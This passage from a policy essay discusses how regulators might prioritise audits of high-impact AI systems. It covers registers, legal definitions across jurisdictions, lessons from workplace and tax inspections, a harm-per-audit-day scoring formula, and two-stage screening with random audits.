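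Counts of AI uses in the US government vary just as much. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, cites a 2020 study that found 157 uses in 64 federal agencies, and a later Government Accountability Office survey that found more than 1,200 current and planned uses. The government's own database listed just over 700 in September 2024. Karanicolas thinks even the larger studies are incomplete.

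A legal duty to publish doesn't guarantee useful information. Since February 2025, Australian federal agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI, but ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many are hard to find or uninformative. To choose audits, a regulator mostly needs to know how many people the system scores, what happens to someone with a bad score, and who keeps the decision records. A register entry could cover all three in a few lines.

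Regulators can also use incident reports to find systems that no register lists. In December 2026, Denmark's data protection authority announced closer scrutiny of the accidental use of personal data in publicly available AI tools, because it had received many reports of data breaches (Datatilsynet's *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026)). Organisations are legally required to report breaches and can usually tell when one has happened. Incident reports are less likely to reveal biased scores, because bias causes no such event. For example, even if DUO had reported every incident it knew of for a decade, its reports might not have mentioned the ethnic gap in its checks.

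### Four definitions of a high-impact system

Laws narrow the choice of systems to audit by placing extra duties on those that can do serious harm. The EU, South Korea, the US federal government and Canada define these systems differently.

| Rules | Which systems count | Who decides whether a system counts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III | Listed uses in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and policing | The provider |
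| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | AI that may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields, including health care, hiring and lending | The company, which can ask the science ministry to confirm |
| US memorandum M-25-21 (2025) | Federal agencies' AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety | The agency |
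| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making (2019) | Systems that make or support federal administrative decisions, sorted into four levels by a scored questionnaire | The department |

In each case, the organisation that builds or uses the system makes the first judgement, and it has an incentive to choose the answer that means less work.

The EU list also exempts a system used in one of the eight areas if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. Software that sorts CVs by file type could qualify, but software that ranks applicants could not, because the exemption never applies to systems that profile people. The European Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register the systems they had exempted. Parliament and the Council kept the requirement but simplified what providers have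 to enter, according to the briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A regulator could read the providers' reasons in 50 random entries and see how many of those exemptions were wrong, which would take far less time than 50 audits. But the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so the entries will be of little help before then.

The EU list also leaves out some simpler systems that do the same work. The Act's preamble excludes software that only applies rules written by people, so DUO's formula for student grants would probably not count as AI. Canada's directive covers rule-based systems too. That seems better for choosing audits, since losing a grant harms a student just as much when the formula is simple.

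The American definition depends on the words "principal basis". An agency can argue that a fraud score is only one of several things its caseworkers consider. Similarly, an employer in New York can avoid the hiring law by giving an interview more weight than an automated score. The memorandum also covers only the federal government's own systems, not those of private lenders or employers.

Canada uses a questionnaire to sort systems into four risk levels. The department answers roughly a hundred questions about the decision, the people it affects, the data and the safeguards. The system's risk score is its risk points as a percentage of the maximum, and each level covers a quarter of the scale. If the department earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards, the risk score falls by 15%. For example, a system with a risk score of 55% is at level III, where a person has to make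 the final decision. With enough safeguards, its score drops below 50%, which moves it to level II, where the system may decide alone.

Giving departments credit for safeguards encourages them to adopt more, but the credit depends on the departments' own reports. An auditor choosing between Canadian systems would do better to rank them by their scores before the credit lowers them, and to check the departments' claims about safeguards.

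### Why a category isn't a work plan

Suppose a regulator has ten inspectors, each with 150 days a year for audits, and a full audit takes 50 inspector-days. The regulator can do 30 audits a year. If its country uses 2,000 high-impact systems, auditing them all will take about 67 years, and many will have changed several times before the regulator reaches them.

The category also treats very different systems alike. Under the EU Act, a tool that shortlists applicants for a bakery with 12 staff belongs to the same class as one that screens half a million people a year for a supermarket chain. This makes sense for legal duties, which every provider can follow at the same time, but it doesn't help an inspector decide which systems to audit first.

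*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) follows the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin in listing five tasks for a risk-based regulator. The regulator has to define who or what is at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risks, sort them into categories, and allocate its staff and money according to those categories. AI laws have mostly done the first four, at least roughly, but leave the fifth to each regulator.

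### Complaints, sweeps, scores and random selection

Regulators usually start with complaints, which take little effort to collect and each identify a person who may have been harmed. But New York's regulator received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years, in a city with millions of workers. Some countries also lack a working complaints route. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Danes had nowhere in Denmark to complain under AI rules that had just started to apply, because the country had not yet named a supervisor.

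Complaints are more useful when someone collects them. Journalists found the pattern in the Dutch student grant checks by pooling the experience of 32 lawyers, each of whom had seen only some of the cases. A regulator could do this regularly by asking legal aid offices, unions and ombudsmen what they see, and by counting successful appeals against each agency's decisions. Appeals are useful because people can lodge them without knowing that an algorithm was involved.

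In a sector sweep, a regulator puts the same questions to many organisations of one kind. In *The Ombudsman inquires about municipalities' use of AI for case processing*, Denmark's parliamentary ombudsman describes writing to Copenhagen, Aarhus, Odense and at least three smaller municipalities about their use of AI in handling cases. Letters take little effort, and the replies are easy to compare. They may also show that several municipalities use the same provider, in which case one audit can help all of them. However, an official may not think of a scoring formula in a spreadsheet as AI, and will then reply that the municipality has none.

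Denmark's first inspections under the AI Act looked for banned practices, the law's most serious category. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announced in September that the agency had finished these inspections, which covered telemarketing among other industries. The Danish act published by Retsinformation makes the agency responsible for several of the bans, including those on manipulating people and on inferring workers' emotions. Telemarketing is a sensible place to look for both, since call centres try to persuade people and can record their employees' voices all day. But the legal timetable largely determined what to audit first, because the bans have applied since February 2025, whereas the duties for hiring and welfare systems are still a year away. An authority that starts with the bans will not reach those systems, which are legal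 in principle and probably far more common.

The Estonian commissioner's office instead examined three of the country's 140 or so uses of AI: Bürokratt, a network of government chatbots; OTT, which helps the unemployment fund estimate how likely jobseekers are to find work; and the automatic passport gates at the border. The three are different enough to raise different kinds of problems, which suited a project preparing a general checklist for public bodies. Because they weren't chosen at random, the findings can't show how common bias is among the rest.

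| How the regulator chooses | Whom it misses |
|---|---|
| Complaints | People who don't know a system scored them, or can't afford the time to complain |
| Incident reports | People harmed gradually, without any event that the organisation would notice |
| Sector sweep | Everyone outside the sector, and people scored by tools that officials don't regard as AI |
| Risk score | People affected by unlisted systems, or by harms the score's designers didn't think of |
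| Random selection | Most people affected by the worst systems, because the draw usually picks others |

Random selection shows regulators what the other methods are missing, although it looks like the worst choice for finding as much harm as possible this year. Rotterdam's fraud model learned from people the city already suspected, and a regulator that bases next year's plan only on this year's findings will make the same mistake with organisations.

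### What workplace and tax inspectors have learned

There is little evidence yet on how to choose which AI systems to audit first, but other inspectorates have faced the same problem for decades. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration once ran a programme that inspected workplaces picked at random from a list of those with high injury rates. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used that random selection to measure the effect of the inspections. On average, each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction.

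They then used machine learning to estimate what would have happened if the agency had chosen differently. The agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the workplaces where an inspection was likely to prevent the most. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. This result is encouraging for AI regulators, who have very little idea which companies will respond well to an audit but can make a reasonable guess at which systems affect the most people.

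These gains are estimates, since the agency never tried the new rules. They also depended on the agency's years of injury figures for each workplace, and no AI regulator has comparable records of wrongful fraud investigations or unfair rejections. If AI regulators chose some systems to audit at random from the start, they could at least begin to measure what an audit prevents.

Tax audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) show how targeting can go wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it doesn't know anyone's race when it selects returns. The range is wide because the researchers had to estimate race from names and addresses. Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income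 workers.

The researchers simulated other ways of selecting returns among those claimants. If the IRS had tried to find as much unpaid tax as possible, it would not have audited Black claimants at a higher rate than others. Three other policies tended to raise their rate:

- Keeping down the share of audits that find nothing to correct.
- Looking for wrongly claimed credits and ignoring other unpaid tax.
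- Limiting the number of complicated returns, which take longer to audit.

The better aim for an AI regulator is to reduce harm as much as possible, even if more of its audits then find nothing. A regulator could easily aim instead to find a violation in most audits, or to finish as many audits as possible, because both sound like good management. Either target will tend to lead it to small public bodies with simple systems and poor paperwork, and away from large companies with complex models and good lawyers.

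### A score for each audit day

One way to put this into practice is to estimate how much harm an audit would correct for each day it takes:

value per audit day = people affected × chance of harm × severity × chance that the audit corrects it ÷ days

Here the chance of harm is the regulator's estimate of how likely the system is to be causing the harm in question. Severity is a weight for how bad one kind of harm is relative to another. Suppose a regulator is choosing between a city's welfare fraud score and a hiring screen that many employers use. It gives unfair rejection by the hiring screen a weight of 1. It gives unfair treatment by the welfare score a weight of 5, because people can lose the money they live on.

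| | Welfare score | Hiring screen |
|---|---|---|
| People affected in a year | 30,000 | 400,000 |
| Chance of harm | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Severity | 5 | 1 |
| Chance that the audit corrects it | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Days | 60 | 40 |
| **Value per audit day** | **375** | **600** |

The hiring screen comes first because it affects 13 times as many people and takes less time to audit, although it is less likely to cause harm and any harm would be milder.

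The order isn't very stable, though. If the regulator doubles the severity weight for welfare to 10, the welfare score rises to 750 and comes first. The two are level at a weight of 8. So the ranking depends on whether unfair treatment by the welfare system is more or less than eight times as bad as unfair treatment in hiring, and no amount of data can answer that. The other guesses matter as well:

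| Change to the original figures | Welfare score | Hiring screen | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 375 | 600 | Hiring |
| Welfare severity is 10 | 750 | 600 | Welfare |
| Chance of harm from the hiring screen is 0.05 | 375 | 300 | Welfare |
| The welfare audit takes 30 days | 750 | 600 | Welfare |
| Only the 1,500 people investigated and the 300,000 rejected count as affected | 19 | 450 | Hiring |

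The last row shows an easy mistake to make. The weight of 5 was an average for everyone the welfare system scored, most of whom never noticed it. If the regulator counts only the people who were investigated, it must give each of them a much higher weight. Otherwise, a system that seriously harms a few people will rank below one that inconveniences many.

The formula is still worth using, because using it makes the regulator write down its guesses, and colleagues can then debate the ones that matter. The ranking also doesn't need to be right at every position. A regulator with 100 days can audit both systems, so their order hardly matters. The scores need to separate the systems worth auditing this year from those that can wait, and many of these will have very different scores. A sensible check is to calculate the ranking with several sets of weights. Systems that rank near the top every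 time can go straight into the plan, and staff can then discuss the ones whose rank changes.

### Who sets the weights

Inspectors are well placed to estimate how long an audit takes and how often companies comply, but they have no special knowledge of how many unfair job rejections are as bad as one wrongly stopped benefit. Fry argues that risk calculations tend to reproduce existing inequalities, because they depend on judgements about whose interests matter most, and marginalised groups rarely take part in making them.

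If officials set severity by the amount of money at stake, a wrongly refused mortgage will always outweigh a stopped welfare payment, although the second may leave someone without food. People who receive welfare would probably notice this problem at once. Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients objected to the city's fraud model long before anyone had measured its bias. A regulator could ask such groups to comment on how it weights different harms before it uses those weights.

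But consultation won't produce agreement on the weights, so someone has to decide them. It seems best for the regulator to propose the weights, publish them with its reasons, and let parliament or the responsible minister object. Companies might use the published weights to work out how likely they are to be audited. Keeping the scores of individual systems confidential would remove most of that risk, and so would auditing some systems at random.

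### Rare but grave harms

The formula is weakest for systems that will probably do no harm but could do severe harm. Suppose software decides which emergency calls get an ambulance first. It handles 20,000 calls a year, and the regulator estimates the chance of a serious fault at 1 in 1,000 and gives the resulting deaths a weight of 1,000. With a 0.5 chance of correction and 50 days of work, the audit's value is 200, so it ranks below the other two. If the chance of a fault is really 1 in 100, the value is 2,000 and the audit should come first by a wide margin. If it is 1 in 10,000, the value is 20.

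Nobody can use experience to tell these chances apart, because even the highest of them would produce very few cases to learn from. Karanicolas similarly argues that risk assessment in general works better for harms that are predictable and easy to quantify than for unknown ones, and better for structural harms than for harms to individuals. Karanicolas advises agencies to allow for worst-case scenarios, even those they judge unlikely.

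A regulator can set aside part of its time, perhaps a fifth, for systems whose plausible failures include death, wrongful imprisonment or the loss of a home. It could rank these systems by how long ago anyone independent last examined them, without having to guess how likely each one is to fail. The drawback is that some of these audits will find nothing while an ordinary hiring tool goes on rejecting people unfairly. A regulator can't avoid that trade-off entirely, but setting a fixed share of time limits it and makes it visible.

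### Checking many systems before auditing a few

A regulator can first run a short output audit of many systems and reserve full audits for those with unexplained gaps. The early results make its guesses about the chance of harm much more accurate.

Denmark's data protection authority has used a similar plan. In 2024 it surveyed how employers monitor their staff, and it used the results to plan targeted inspections for 2026, according to GRC Report's *Denmark’s Data Protection Authority Draws a Hard Line on AI*. Two years is a long gap, since many employers will have bought new software by then. A regulator that asks for decision records could reasonably aim for a gap of a few months.

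In the first stage, the regulator sends each deployer the same short form. The deployer reports how many people in each group the system scored, how many it flagged or rejected, how many of those decisions staff changed, and how many turned out to be right. It also reports what the system predicts and when the provider last changed the system. The regulator should choose a small sample of case numbers itself and check that the records match the totals. If there is a large gap, the deployer gets a chance to explain it.

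If the explanation isn't convincing, the inspectors move to the second stage and ask for development data, documents or a chance to test the model. The order in which the EU Act grants access fits this two-stage approach fairly well.

How well the first stage works depends on what the form asks. A comparison of selection rates by the obvious groups would have given mixed results in the cases where the facts are now known:

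| System | What a comparison of selection rates would have shown | Would it have led to a full audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch student grant checks | A sixfold gap by ethnic background, but only after matching with national statistics | Yes, with the matching |
| Rotterdam's fraud model | A small gap by sex and large ones by language and parenthood | Yes, if the form asked about more than sex |
| Recruitment in Barcelona | An impact ratio of 0.76 for women in full-time jobs | Yes |
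| American care-management score | Black patients selected more often than white patients | No, or for the wrong reason |
| Epic's original sepsis alert | Nothing about its main fault, which affected patients generally | No |

The questions about what the system predicts and how many decisions were right are meant to catch cases like the two hospital systems. They work only if the person reading the answers notices what is wrong, and someone with 200 forms to read will miss some faults.

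### Does the plan find more?

A rough calculation shows how good the first check has to be. Suppose the regulator with 1,500 audit days concentrates on 200 systems, 20 of which have a serious problem. Assume also that a full audit takes 50 days and always finds any serious problem.

Suppose a regulator has 1,500 days to audit 200 systems, 20 of which have problems, and a full audit takes 50 days. If it picks systems at random, it can audit 30 and will find 3 problems on average. If it first spends 3 days checking each system, that takes 600 days and leaves enough for 18 full audits. Suppose the check catches 70% of the problem systems and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It then flags 14 problem systems and 18 sound ones. If the regulator audits 15 of the flagged systems and 3 that passed, it will find, on average, about 6.6 problems in the first group and 0.1 in the second.

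| Share of problem systems that the first check catches | Problems found in a year |
|---|---|
| 70% | 6.7 |
| 40% | 4.8 |
| 20% | 3.0 |
| No first check, 30 random full audits | 3.0 |

With a good check, the two-stage plan finds more than twice as many problems, and it still finds more with a fairly poor one. The advantage disappears only when the check misses four out of five problems. A check could be that bad if most deployers have no data on ethnic origin and the form asks about nothing else.

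False alarms can also use up the time saved. If the form compares five pairs of groups and flags any difference that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, a sound system has about a 23% chance of being flagged (1 − 0.95⁵), assuming the comparisons are independent. That would mean 41 false alarms among the 180 sound systems instead of 18. The regulator can reduce this number by also requiring the gap to be large enough to matter, or by asking for a second period of records before it sends inspectors. It could also rank the flagged systems with the formula above, which should work better now because the chance of harm is no longer just a guess.

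### Random audits of the systems that passed

Companies will learn what the first check covers. A provider can adjust a hiring tool until its selection rates look even, as the New York rules already encourage, and change nothing else. If systems that pass never face a full audit, the first check will gradually come to measure how well companies prepare for it.

The three random audits in the example are meant to prevent this, but only six of the 168 systems that passed have a serious problem, so the chance that the audits include at least one of them is only about 10%. If all three audits found nothing, the regulator could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 63% of the systems that passed have a serious problem.

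Thirty clean results would lower that figure to about 10%, which is much more useful, but collecting them would take a decade at three random audits a year. The regulator could do more random audits each year, but each extra one would replace an audit of a flagged system, which is far more likely to find a problem (44% against 4%).

Regulators would gather results more quickly if they pooled them. If ten national regulators used the same form and each did three random audits in a year, they would have 30 results. They would have to agree on what counts as a serious problem and share findings that companies will want to keep confidential. Regulators in countries that use the same provider's tool could also divide the full audits between them.

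When a regulator picks systems for random audits, it could give a system that scores 400,000 people a higher chance of selection than one that scores 400, and correct for this when it estimates how common problems are. When a random audit finds a fault, the inspectors should work out which question would have revealed it and add that question to next year's form.
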